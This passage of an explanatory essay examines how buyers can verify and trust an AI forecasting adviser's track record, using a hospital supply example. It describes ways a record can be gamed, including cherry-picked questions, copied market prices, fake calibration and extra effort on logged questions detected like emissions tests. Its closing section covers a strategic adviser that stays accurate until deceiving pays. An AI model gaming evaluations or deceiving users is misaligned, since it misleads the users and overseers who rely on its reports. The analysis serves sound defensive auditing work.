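1. The vendor starts the adviser in a protected area of the processor, where even the machine's operator can't read or alter its memory.
2. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and the software checks the weights against the manifest.
3. The software creates a signing key that never leaves the protected area.
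4. The processor signs a report containing the software's hash and the public half of that key, using another key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. The adviser signs each forecast with its own key, and an auditor checks both signatures and compares the hash with the manifest.

How much confidential computing slows a system depends on the chip and the setup. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that a recent chip could do 1–3% less work, but 30–40% less with standard software settings. On an older chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that answers took about 21% longer with one model and 27–30% with another. Any of these slowdowns would be minor for 50 forecasts a week.

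Attestation shows that a particular program produced the forecast, provided the chip manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted a key from a chip. Someone still has to read the program, because it could pass every question to another company's model. If the vendor rents its model, attestation from the vendor's own hardware covers only the scaffold, and the model's developer would have to attest to the rest.

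### Running the forecast again

An auditor with the files can also repeat a forecast. The vendor logs the settings, the random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices), and the complete input, including every page the adviser retrieved. The auditor runs the same version with the logged input, settings and seed, then compares the result with the original forecast.

The auditor needs to repeat only a random sample of the forecasts. If a different model produced 10% of the year's forecasts, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). The check requires 30 extra runs and a computer large enough for the model.

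The same model can give different results for identical inputs. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. Some software removes this effect, and methods such as TOPLOC can check a calculation despite small differences, but both need the provider's cooperation. Otherwise, an auditor who reruns the model has to allow some tolerance. If the log has 30% and the new run gives 28%, the difference could come from rounding or from an employee changing the number by hand.

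A retired model is a bigger obstacle, because fixing the seed doesn't help if the developer has withdrawn that version. The vendor should leave a copy with a third party when possible, though vendors that rent their models usually can't.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and, after each answer, computes a proof that the committed weights turn this input into this output. Anyone can then check the proof. In *NanoZK* (2026), the checker also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity, and the developer can prove each layer of the model separately, on many machines at once.

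A proof takes much longer to make than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a developer trained a model, reports 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens (words or word fragments).

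Suppose the hospitals' adviser reads 10,000 tokens of shipping data and news for each forecast. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to the text's length, a model of that size would need over 40 minutes per forecast, or about 35 hours for a week's 50 forecasts. The real figure would be much higher, because the time for the slowest step grows with the square of the text's length, and leading models are much larger. But the vendor could commit to its forecasts by Monday's deadline and prove a random sample of them later in the week.

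*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method. The provider commits to all intermediate values of the calculation and reveals only those on one path through the model. Committing takes 6 milliseconds and checking takes 12, with about 3.4 megabytes of data to send. The evidence is weaker because the client checks only a small part of the calculation.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a proof covers only a precisely specified computation. An employee could add "the answer is 30%" to the input, and the committed model would repeat it. The proof would still be valid, even though a person had made the forecast.

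Live web search leaves the same gap, because a proof or a repeated run shows what the model did with the text it received but not where the text came from. Logging the retrieved pages lets an auditor compare them with other copies. Secure hardware can also run the search program, so that its signature covers the connection to the news site. But a manifest can't keep the search engine from changing, because another company owns it and may rank pages differently later.

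### When a new version takes over

Even a perfect link between forecasts and the version that made them creates a problem, because versions don't last. If the vendor replaces its model every four months, each version makes about 870 forecasts, but the manager needed about 1,160 to confirm an edge of the size in the earlier example. No version will have a long enough record if each one starts from zero.

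Crediting the whole product solves this. Hospitals buy the product, and its scaffold and data may matter as much as the model. But the vendor can then move customers to a cheaper model and still benefit from the old record, because the average barely changes. After 2,600 forecasts with a Brier score of 0.064, a new version that scores 0.074 for ten weeks raises the product's average to only about 0.0656.

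If the manager credits the record to the developer instead, it becomes evidence about whether the developer's next version is likely to be good. The relevant sample size is then the number of upgrades, not the number of forecasts. If a developer has made six upgrades and none made the adviser worse, the manager still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that as many as 39% of its upgrades do harm (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

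The best compromise is a product record that marks every change of version and links neighbouring versions by running both for a while. Suppose the old version beat a constant forecast of 8% by 0.0096 over 2,600 deliveries, with a standard error of 0.0026. For the next eight weeks, both versions commit to forecasts for the same 400 deliveries, and the new one scores 0.002 worse. If their forecasts typically differ by five percentage points, the standard error of that difference is only 0.0014, because the outcomes are the same for both. The new version's estimated edge is then

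```
0.0096 − 0.002 = 0.0076
standard error = √(0.0026² + 0.0014²) ≈ 0.003
```

The new version's edge would have a standard error of about 0.0066 if estimated from its own eight weeks alone, so an edge of 0.0076 could easily be luck. With the link, that edge is two and a half standard errors above zero. Each further upgrade adds another error term of 0.0014 under the square root, so the standard error would be about 0.0042 after six upgrades. These standard errors assume that deliveries are independent, and a port strike would make all of them larger.

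An eight-week overlap for every edited prompt would be excessive. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for safety reporting that could work here too. A developer would log any change to a component, update the documentation if the system's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts drifted past a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation if the system's abilities changed substantially. The vendor could run both versions on last week's inputs and start an overlap only if the forecasts differed noticeably.

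The vendor has to name the new version before the overlap begins, so that it can't run 20 candidates and pick whichever happened to score best. The vendor also needs access to the old model, which the developer may have withdrawn, though other hosts sometimes keep a model longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days, long enough for an overlap. But Abraham and Bucknall also found that hosts can run the same model with different filters or numerical precision, so the vendor should first check that the hosted copy's forecasts match the old ones.

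An overlap also tests the two versions only under the conditions of those weeks. If no port closes and no factory burns down, they may score almost the same, and the manager won't learn whether the new version would have predicted last winter's saline shortage.

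## Gaming a record in which every entry is genuine

A track record can make an adviser look better than it is even if the vendor committed to every forecast on time, left none out and ran the same version throughout. This is because the vendor may have influenced which questions count and how much effort goes into answering them.

### Easy questions and loose wording

Suppose half of the hospitals' 50 suppliers miss 1% of their deliveries and the other half miss 15%, which gives the usual four misses a week. An adviser that knows only each supplier's miss rate has an expected Brier score of 0.069 on the full list. If the vendor's log covers only the reliable half, the expected score is 0.010. The log has no gaps, because the vendor never promised to forecast the other suppliers.

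Forethought saw a similar risk in its proposed reliability ratings, which could encourage people to make only boring claims, and suggested also tracking who makes interesting ones. A good baseline largely solves this problem for the adviser, because its edge over predictions based on each supplier's own miss rate is zero on both lists.

But a vendor can also look for questions with a weak baseline. Suppose hardly anyone trades on a certain prediction market at weekends, so a price stays at 60% after Sunday's news has raised the true probability to 90%. A vendor that finds 35 such questions and copies the market on 315 others can expect an average edge of +0.009, about three standard errors above zero. The vendor has shown that it can spot neglected markets, but that doesn't help a manager who wants advice about gloves.

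Foresight Arena limits this by giving every agent the same list of heavily traded markets, though Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that a different choice of markets would produce different rankings. They also consider scoring each agent only on questions where its forecast clearly differs from the market's, but that would again let agents choose their questions. The agent in the example would raise its average edge from 0.009 to 0.09 without making a single new forecast. The evidence for its skill would be no stronger, because forecasts copied from the market add neither edge nor noise. The buyer can guard against this better by drawing questions at random from those its staff really ask.

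An adviser can also easily raise its score by exploiting loosely worded questions. Suppose a market gives a 10% chance that two companies will "announce a partnership" by June, and the adviser notices that a routine filing due in May will count under the rules. It forecasts 100% and gains an edge of 0.81 on that question. One such question in 50 adds 0.016 to its average edge, nearly as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market on ForecastBench. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially, so a system that is good at predicting the graders could benefit from this too.

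Before the outcome is known, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts can flag any question whose resolution rules might give a different answer than its plain meaning would. The scorekeeper can then report the adviser's edge with and without the flagged questions.

### Copying the crowd

An adviser can score well on prediction-market questions by looking up the market price and repeating it. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can make a claim to "match human performance" circular, since the human forecasts may be in the model's training data or search results. On the forecasting site Manifold, for example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasons.

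Paleka and colleagues propose measuring the system's edge over the crowd, which would let testers give it the market price openly. A system that only copies the price has zero edge, but only if the baseline is the price at the moment of the forecast. Suppose an organiser records prices at 9:00 and accepts forecasts until 17:00. If a price moves from 60% to 70% in between and the new price is right, an agent that copies it at 17:00 gains an expected edge of 0.01.

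An adviser that copies other forecasts can still be useful to someone who wants to know about an election. But nobody bets on the hospitals' glove deliveries, so the adviser would have no odds to copy, and the purchasing manager should give little weight to a record it could have earned by copying. If she tests two advisers herself, sealed commitments will stop one from copying the other.

### Betting everything on one scenario

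A proper score rewards honesty when forecasters want the best average score. But if a contest pays only the winner, or a buyer hires whoever tops a leaderboard, forecasters aim to finish first instead. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with an even chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win, although her forecast is exactly right.

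Linked questions make such gambles more effective. Suppose dockworkers are about to vote on a strike, with even odds. If they strike, each of the next 100 deliveries through the port has a two-thirds chance of failing, and if they don't, each has a one-third chance. An honest adviser gives every delivery a 50% risk. A second adviser bets on the strike and says 67% throughout, while a third bets against it and says 33%. (This adapts a toy example that Paleka and colleagues built from coin flips and the logarithmic score.)

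| Forecast for every delivery | Expected Brier score if they strike | If they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest adviser has the best average but comes first only about 4% of the time. With 20 deliveries it would come first about 18% of the time, so in this case a longer record makes the best forecaster less likely to win.

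Human contestants play this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether language models gamble like this on their own, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other. But a developer could instruct its adviser to assume that the strike will happen.

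Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own major uncertainties. In the strike example, a gambler loses three times as much from a wrong bet as it gains from a right one. Over ten such periods, it would have to guess right at least eight times to beat the honest adviser, and the chance of that is about 5%.

### A lottery that rewards honest forecasts

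Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proved that a contest has to choose its winner partly by chance if honesty is always to be the single best strategy. Without chance, small changes to a forecast often make no difference to who wins. In their contest, each of the n forecasters starts with an equal chance, which then rises or falls according to how their own score compares with the average score of the others:

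```
chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n
```

The score is one minus the Brier score. If the event in the earlier example happens, Alice scores 0.75, Bob 0.99 and Charlie 0.19, so their chances are about 39%, 51% and 11%. If it doesn't happen, Bob's and Charlie's figures are swapped. Alice therefore has a 39% chance either way, and the other two average 31%. If she claimed to be 100% sure, her average chance would fall to 30%.

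When there are many questions, the organiser picks one at random and runs the lottery on that question alone. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, even if the questions are linked, but with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Under this rule, a perfect forecaster among the 173 bots in this spring's FutureEval would have won at most about 1% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues also designed a version that runs a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost always wins, but only if the questions are independent, and a port strike would link them by affecting several outcomes at once.

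Choosing a winner this way can also take many questions. According to Frongillo and colleagues, the original guarantee required about a million to choose, from 100 forecasters, one whose accuracy was within 0.1 of the best. They showed that fewer are enough, but that the number still grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They then proposed a method that limits how much any single forecast can affect the choice of winner. With this method, forecasters do best by reporting something close to their beliefs, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

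The hospitals can pay their vendor a bonus that rises steadily with its score. The vendor then has no reason to gamble on coming first, so the hospitals don't need a lottery.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A vendor might advertise that its adviser is calibrated. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can become calibrated, whatever happens, by choosing its forecasts partly at random.

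A weaker test shows how this is possible. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a test that only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of the event. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by starting with 50%, then saying 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than a half, so after 2,600 deliveries the average forecast is within 0.02 percentage points of the actual miss rate. The forecaster is just repeating the last result, saying 100% after a miss and 0% otherwise.

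A full calibration test checks each stated probability separately, and a forecaster can beat it only by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a version in which the forecaster says only 25% or 75%. The forecaster passes if the event happens no more than half the time after a forecast of 25%, and at least half the time after a forecast of 75%. Suppose the event has happened 18 times after 40 forecasts of 75%, which is two too few, and 31 times after 60 forecasts of 25%, which is one too many. The forecaster now says 25% with probability two-thirds and 75% with probability one-third, favouring the forecast with the smaller error.

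Whatever the outcome, the expected increase in one error offsets the expected decrease in the other, so the sum of their squares grows by at most a quarter per forecast on average. After 2,600 forecasts, the errors typically total 25 events or fewer, about 1% of the record, and that share shrinks as the record grows. The same method works for finer probability scales.

Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a cleverer test doesn't solve the problem. Their result covers any pass-or-fail test that uses only the forecasts and outcomes so far, and that almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities but knows how the test works can pass it almost as reliably. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the probabilities. If the opponent had to reveal them first, the forecaster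 could pass by repeating them. When both sides can randomise, the order of play makes no difference, so some random strategy must pass almost as reliably even if the opponent reveals nothing.

These results have two limits as an argument against trusting track records. They prove that a winning strategy exists, but it may be too hard to compute for a complicated test. They also don't cover tests that require a real edge over a baseline, such as market prices. If those prices are already right, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has no edge and fails, so such a test doesn't meet Olszewski and Sandroni's second condition.

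The edge does have to be large enough to count as evidence of skill. Pomatto shows that a forecaster who knows nothing can nearly always beat a fixed benchmark by a tiny amount. Suppose the market gives each of ten events a 50% chance, making all 1,024 sequences of outcomes equally likely. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, treats it as impossible and spreads its probability over the others. Unless that sequence comes up, the forecaster gets a better logarithmic score than the market. But the imaginary bettor who starts with $1 and follows the forecasts ends up with only $1.001, and good evidence of an edge would take $20.

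Olszewski and Sandroni describe another defence against gaming: asking for forecasts about situations that haven't arisen, such as the chance of rain on Wednesday if it rains on Tuesday. This could suit AI advisers, because a tester can run a frozen copy on invented histories, which is impossible with a human expert. However, the known tests of this kind can't always be completed in a finite time.

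A forecaster who does know the true probabilities can also hide them while staying calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, a 2024 paper, shows that an expert can pass a calibration test by blending its honest forecasts into less informative ones, as long as the blended forecasts are right on average. Suppose the risk of a miss is 30% for ten glove deliveries and 5% for 20 others, and the vendor owns part of the glove supplier. If the adviser reports 13.3% for all 30, it will be calibrated, since it can expect four misses. But the manager gains from switching suppliers only when the risk is above 15%, so she never moves the glove order.

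### Testing two forecasters against each other

Comparing forecasters on the same events restores much of the power that these tests lose. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision, within a fixed time. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) explains that the test can fail if the ignorant expert's forecasts turn out close to the informed one's. It then matters little which one the manager follows.

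The comparison uses the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what then happened. Suppose adviser A gives each of ten deliveries a 40% risk, adviser B gives each a 10% risk, and four fail. The ratio of their probabilities for the whole sequence is

```
(0.4/0.1)⁴ × (0.6/0.9)⁶ ≈ 22
```

Kavaler and Smorodinsky convert such ratios into ratings that add up to one, here about 0.96 for A and 0.04 for B. They also describe a cross-calibration test, which would separately examine the deliveries where A said 40% and B said 10%. The miss rate on those deliveries can't match both forecasts, so an ignorant forecaster can no longer pass just by balancing its own totals.

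A comparison only shows which forecaster is better. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, it rains on half of all days, and one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain while the other always gives 10%. The first should win, although both are wrong. The manager can always include a forecast based on each supplier's past miss rate in the comparison, because it is free.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

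In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence what they predict. Suppose hundreds of hospitals read the adviser's forecast of a national glove shortage. If the adviser forecasts 0%, no hospital hoards gloves and the true risk is 10%. Each additional ten percentage points in the forecast causes enough hoarding to raise the risk by eight points, so a forecast of 100% leads to a risk of 90%.

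Only a forecast of 50% matches the resulting risk of a glove shortage. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both score 0.10, which is better, because they make the outcome much easier to predict. A developer that selects versions of its adviser by Brier score could therefore end up with one that causes glove shortages, without anyone intending it.

Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on outcomes it has influenced. In this example, a forecast of 20% leads to a risk of 26%, so the retrained model forecasts 26%, the next one forecasts 31%, and the forecasts gradually approach 50%. They proved that retraining converges in this way under certain conditions, chiefly that outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts. But the forecast it converges to need not be the one that scores best.

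In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different scoring rule could remove the incentive to distort forecasts. They proved that some rules nearly do for yes/no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited. These rules can bring the forecast with the best expected score as close as desired to one that is still accurate after it has influenced the outcome. No rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

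These adjusted rules can be impractical. One that works for the glove shortage gives a forecast p the score

```
e^(100p) × (1 + 100(x − p))
```

where x is 1 if the shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't, and higher is better. The adviser's best report is then 54%, instead of 0% or 100%. But moving a forecast from 30% to 54% multiplies the possible reward by more than a billion, so a single forecast could outweigh the rest of the year's record.

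The manager has a simpler defence for her weekly deliveries. The adviser commits to all 50 forecasts, and a random draw then picks five that stay sealed until the outcomes are known. Nobody can act on a forecast they haven't seen, so if only the sealed forecasts count toward the vendor's bonus, the adviser gains nothing by influencing events through the forecasts it publishes. However, the manager gets no warning about five deliveries a week and waits ten times as long for a record of the same size.

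Sealing doesn't help if the adviser can affect deliveries in other ways. An adviser with access to the hospitals' ordering system could forecast a late delivery and then delay the paperwork. The adviser being scored therefore shouldn't also handle the orders.

### Extra effort on the questions that count

The vendor can also put more effort into logged questions than into ordinary ones. Suppose each attempt by the model has a random error of about ten percentage points, which raises (worsens) its expected Brier score by 0.01. If the adviser averages ten independent attempts on logged questions, the increase falls to 0.001. The gain of 0.009 is almost as large as the adviser's edge of 0.0096 in the earlier table of deliveries. The vendor could widen the gap further by having an analyst review only the logged forecasts.

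The adviser's software could recognise a logged question by the customer's account, the Monday deadline or the careful resolution rule. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A published hash of the adviser's software wouldn't reveal this unless someone read the hashed code.

An auditor can look for special treatment without waiting for outcomes by resending 20 logged questions through ordinary customer accounts, worded as a busy manager might word them. If the ordinary forecasts vary by ten points from one attempt to the next and the logged ones by only three, the vendor is probably putting more resources into the logged ones.

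The auditor needs a secret sample of real use to find out how well the adviser serves its customers. The vendor commits to every answer it gives. At the end of each week, an unpredictable random draw selects 2% of the questions, and the auditor scores any of their answers that contain a checkable forecast. The vendor can't give the sampled questions special treatment, because the draw comes after the answers.

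With deliveries like the hospitals', reliably detecting a gap of 0.009 would take about 1,800 sampled forecasts, even if the logged record were long enough to have no error of its own. A vendor with 400 customers each asking 50 questions a week would supply that many samples in about five weeks. A single hospital group would need decades, so it has to rely on duplicate questions or join other customers in an audit.

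The sample also exposes customers' questions to a stranger. People tell advisers about illnesses, divorces and unannounced business deals. An auditor can remove names, but the remaining details may still identify someone, and removing too many details makes the forecast impossible to score. Sampling only volunteers protects other customers' privacy, but volunteers may ask different kinds of questions from theirs.

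The hospitals could instead grade their own sampled questions and send the auditor only the probabilities and outcomes, if the auditor will trust their grading. That seems reasonable for glove orders. But patients asking about their test results may well refuse to take part, so the auditor of a medical adviser might have to rely on duplicate questions and volunteers.

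## From past accuracy to trust in the next piece of advice

The purchasing manager's last question was whether the adviser's past calls are relevant to the next case. Suppose its delivery forecasts have beaten the baseline for a year and nobody has gamed the record. The vendor now suggests asking the adviser a bigger question, whether the hospitals should sign a five-year contract that makes the glove supplier their only source of gloves. If the manager trusts the answer because of the record, she is relying on an argument with four premises.

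1. The adviser was accurate on the questions in its record.
2. The new question is similar to those.
3. The same system will answer it.
4. The adviser and its vendor have the same incentives as before.

If all four are true, the adviser will probably be accurate again. The record shows only that the adviser was accurate in the past, though a log that marks every version change can also show that the system is the same. Next Monday's glove forecast is the same kind of question as last Monday's, and the vendor has no more to gain from getting it wrong. The five-year contract is a different kind of question, because none of the adviser's 2,600 forecasts extended more than five days ahead. It may also give the vendor a new incentive, because a supplier that could win five years of orders might offer the vendor a commission.

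The manager can get some idea of how well accuracy carries over to a new subject by checking how much it varies among the old ones. Suppose the hospitals buy ten kinds of product and the adviser's average edge is 0.010. If its true edge has a standard deviation of 0.003 from one kind to the next, its edge on an eleventh kind will probably be between 0.004 and 0.016. If the standard deviation is 0.010, there is about one chance in six that the adviser would do worse than the baseline on the new product. This method only works for products of the same general sort, so the manager can't use it to predict the adviser's accuracy on a five-year contract.

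### Accuracy on new subjects

Several AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Much less is known about their accuracy on other kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the institute had tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand conditional questions. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The manager's question, what will happen if she signs, is also conditional.

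Alexander writes that the best general forecasters, both human and AI, also underestimate AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single surprise proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain by luck. Some experts dispute that forecasters are especially bad at predicting AI progress.

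People who forecast AI progress well have had trouble forecasting other subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo's explanation is that extending trend lines works well for technical progress and badly for political change. This is one author's record, but an average over both kinds of forecast would have misled a reader who cared about only one.

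Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* lists geopolitics, policy, emerging technology and strategic risk as hard cases for AI because they offer little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this claim. Sparse data should also make forecasting harder for people, so the list doesn't show that people would forecast these areas better than AI.

### Longer horizons

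Short-range forecasters learn from frequent correction. The hospitals' adviser gets 50 results a week, while someone who forecasts ten years ahead may get only a few rounds of feedback in a career. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, adds that habits learned on short-range questions may be wrong for long-range ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice about next month but may be bad advice about the next decade.

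His example is a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. A forecaster who correctly says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 in every quiet year, while one who says 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 82%, so after a decade the forecaster who says 0% will probably have the better record. When a pandemic does come, that forecaster scores 1 and the other scores 0.96. The difference offsets the lead gained over 99 quiet years, but a user who had to choose between them by their records before the pandemic would probably have chosen the wrong one.

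There is little evidence on long-range accuracy. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that expert predictions became little better than chance about five years out. He also cites a 2023 study in which experts forecast slow-moving variables in world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07. A forecaster could get the same good score without telling likely events from unlikely ones, by giving every event a 7.6% chance in a set where 7.6% of events happen.

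Two groups with good short-range records can also disagree about the long run. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for its study of existential risk. Members of both groups had earned their reputations on questions that resolved quickly. If both records are good, a user can't tell from them which of the conflicting long-range forecasts to believe.

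An adviser may also lose its advantage on long-range forecasts because distant events are less predictable. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* compares most things people want to predict with next month's weather, where even a very intelligent system could do little better than a simple rule. Its author co-wrote a study of American football, baseball and film revenues in which prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than polls or simple statistical models. If this is right, a good adviser should move its forecasts closer to the base rate the further ahead it predicts. A five-year forecast of 95% would then be a warning sign, even from an adviser whose five-day forecasts of 95% are reliable.

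The manager can measure part of this decline by asking about deliveries one week, one month and three months ahead. If the adviser's edge is 0.010, 0.006 and 0.002 at those horizons, she has good reason to expect almost no edge at one year. A steady edge would be encouraging, although five years is still far outside the range she tested.

### An unwelcome forecast about an AI treaty

In July, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander's movement has put much of its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty, and he didn't accept the forecasts. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the question was probably outside the range of things AI forecasters are good at, and that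 AI experts have outperformed superforecasters on the future of AI. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the systems the first time they really challenged his worldview.

He has a reasonable case. People have tested these systems mostly on elections, wars and other events within about a year, and no treaty of this kind exists to provide a base rate. If forecasters underestimate AI progress, they may also underestimate how alarmed governments will become. The outcome also depends partly on what the movement does, so treating a low forecast as settled could help make it come true.

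But Alexander drew the boundary after he saw the answer. Earlier in the same post, he asked both systems whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Their forecasts were 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster's was 5–10%, and he was pleased with the agreement. He did not object that this question also lies well outside what anyone has tested. His point about AI experts is also weaker than it looks, because a treaty is a political event and Nardo found that the AI experts had a poor record on politics.

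The forecasts may not be unusually low. On Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page, a group of 22 human forecasters put the chance that the two countries would join any treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. Alexander's treaty also has to slow AI down and use cryptographic verification. If between one in seven and one in eleven such treaties met those conditions, the human figures would imply a chance of about 2.2%, the same as Preseen's.

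Weak evidence about an adviser's skill is a reason to give its forecast less weight, but it doesn't improve the user's own estimate. Suppose Alexander would have said 10% by himself. If he averaged the log odds of his figure and a typical AI forecast of 1.5%, he would get about 4%. He could still support the campaign at 4%, or even at 1%, if it raised the chance of a very valuable treaty enough to justify the cost. How much the campaign would raise that chance is a causal question, and AI forecasters have not yet shown that they can answer such questions well.

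He could have avoided looking bad by writing down, before he asked, which subjects he would trust the systems on and how much. The manager should do the same before she asks about the five-year contract.

### An adviser that is accurate until deceiving pays

An adviser can also fail because it has stopped trying to be accurate. A strategic adviser is capable of giving accurate advice, and does so until deceiving the user becomes more advantageous. The strategist may be the vendor, which can change the software's instructions, or the AI system itself, if training has left it with aims that conflict with its users'. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that a misaligned system seeking power could mislead people whenever they could not check its answers. Such a system could still have an excellent track record, because a track record includes only answers that people could check.

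Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is honest and able, 10% that it is strategic and 30% that it is incompetent. An able adviser has a 90% chance of building a good record, whether or not it is honest, and an incompetent one has a 5% chance. To apply Bayes' rule, the manager multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance of a good record, then divides each result by the sum of the three products, 0.645.

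| Type of adviser | Before | Chance of a good record | Product | After one good record | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and able | 60% | 0.90 | 0.540 | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Strategic | 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| Incompetent | 30% | 0.05 | 0.015 | 2.3% | 0.1% |

A good record nearly rules out incompetence but makes it more likely that the adviser is strategic. Honest and strategic advisers pass equally often, so an honest adviser is still six times as likely as a strategic one, and the manager can't reduce the risk of a strategic adviser by collecting more forecasts of the same kind. Before the record, an unfit adviser was three times as likely to be incompetent as strategic, but now it is six times as likely to be strategic as incompetent.

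*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

Suppose the vendor earns $1,000 a week from the hospitals, and a lie that sends an order to a favoured supplier would earn it $5,000 but add ten percentage points to the chance of losing the contract. With 100 weeks left, the lie would cost the vendor $10,000 on average, twice what it would gain. With fewer than 50 weeks left, lying becomes profitable. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, note that when both sides know how many rounds remain, an adviser can avoid lying until the last few to keep its credibility. A lie about the five-year glove contract might earn the vendor $200,000, more than the $100,000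 it would earn from the hospitals over 100 weeks, so lying could be profitable even if discovery were certain.

Discovery is far from certain, because honest advisers make mistakes too. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to advisers whose information is unreliable. They found that opportunists with inside information could manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully exposed.

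Suppose an honest adviser's yes/no calls are right 80% of the time, and a strategic adviser with the same information reverses one call in ten. The strategic adviser will be right 74% of the time, the same record as an honest adviser with slightly worse information. Even if the manager knew that an honest adviser with this information would be right 80% of the time, she would typically need about 285 calls before the evidence favored cheating by 20 to one.

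Reputation can distort honest advice as well. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a user who can't tell whether an adviser shares her aims or always wants the same decision. Suppose the vendor may own part of a replacement supplier and so always want the manager to switch. The old supplier has an even chance of failing, an honest adviser would be right 80% of the time, and the manager thinks there is a 14% chance that this adviser is biased. If it says the supplier will fail, she should raise her estimate of the chance of failure from 50% to about 73%, instead of 80%. If it says the supplier will deliver, she should lower her estimate to 20%, just as she would if she knew the adviser was honest, because a biased one would never say that.

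An honest adviser that wants the manager to listen next time therefore has a reason to say "it will deliver" even when it expects a failure. Morris proves that if the honest adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. In the model, concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps the user learn whether hers is biased. Any of these effects can outweigh the others. An AI vendor that feared accusations of bias might similarly instruct its adviser never to recommend a partner's products, and its customers would not be told when those products were best.

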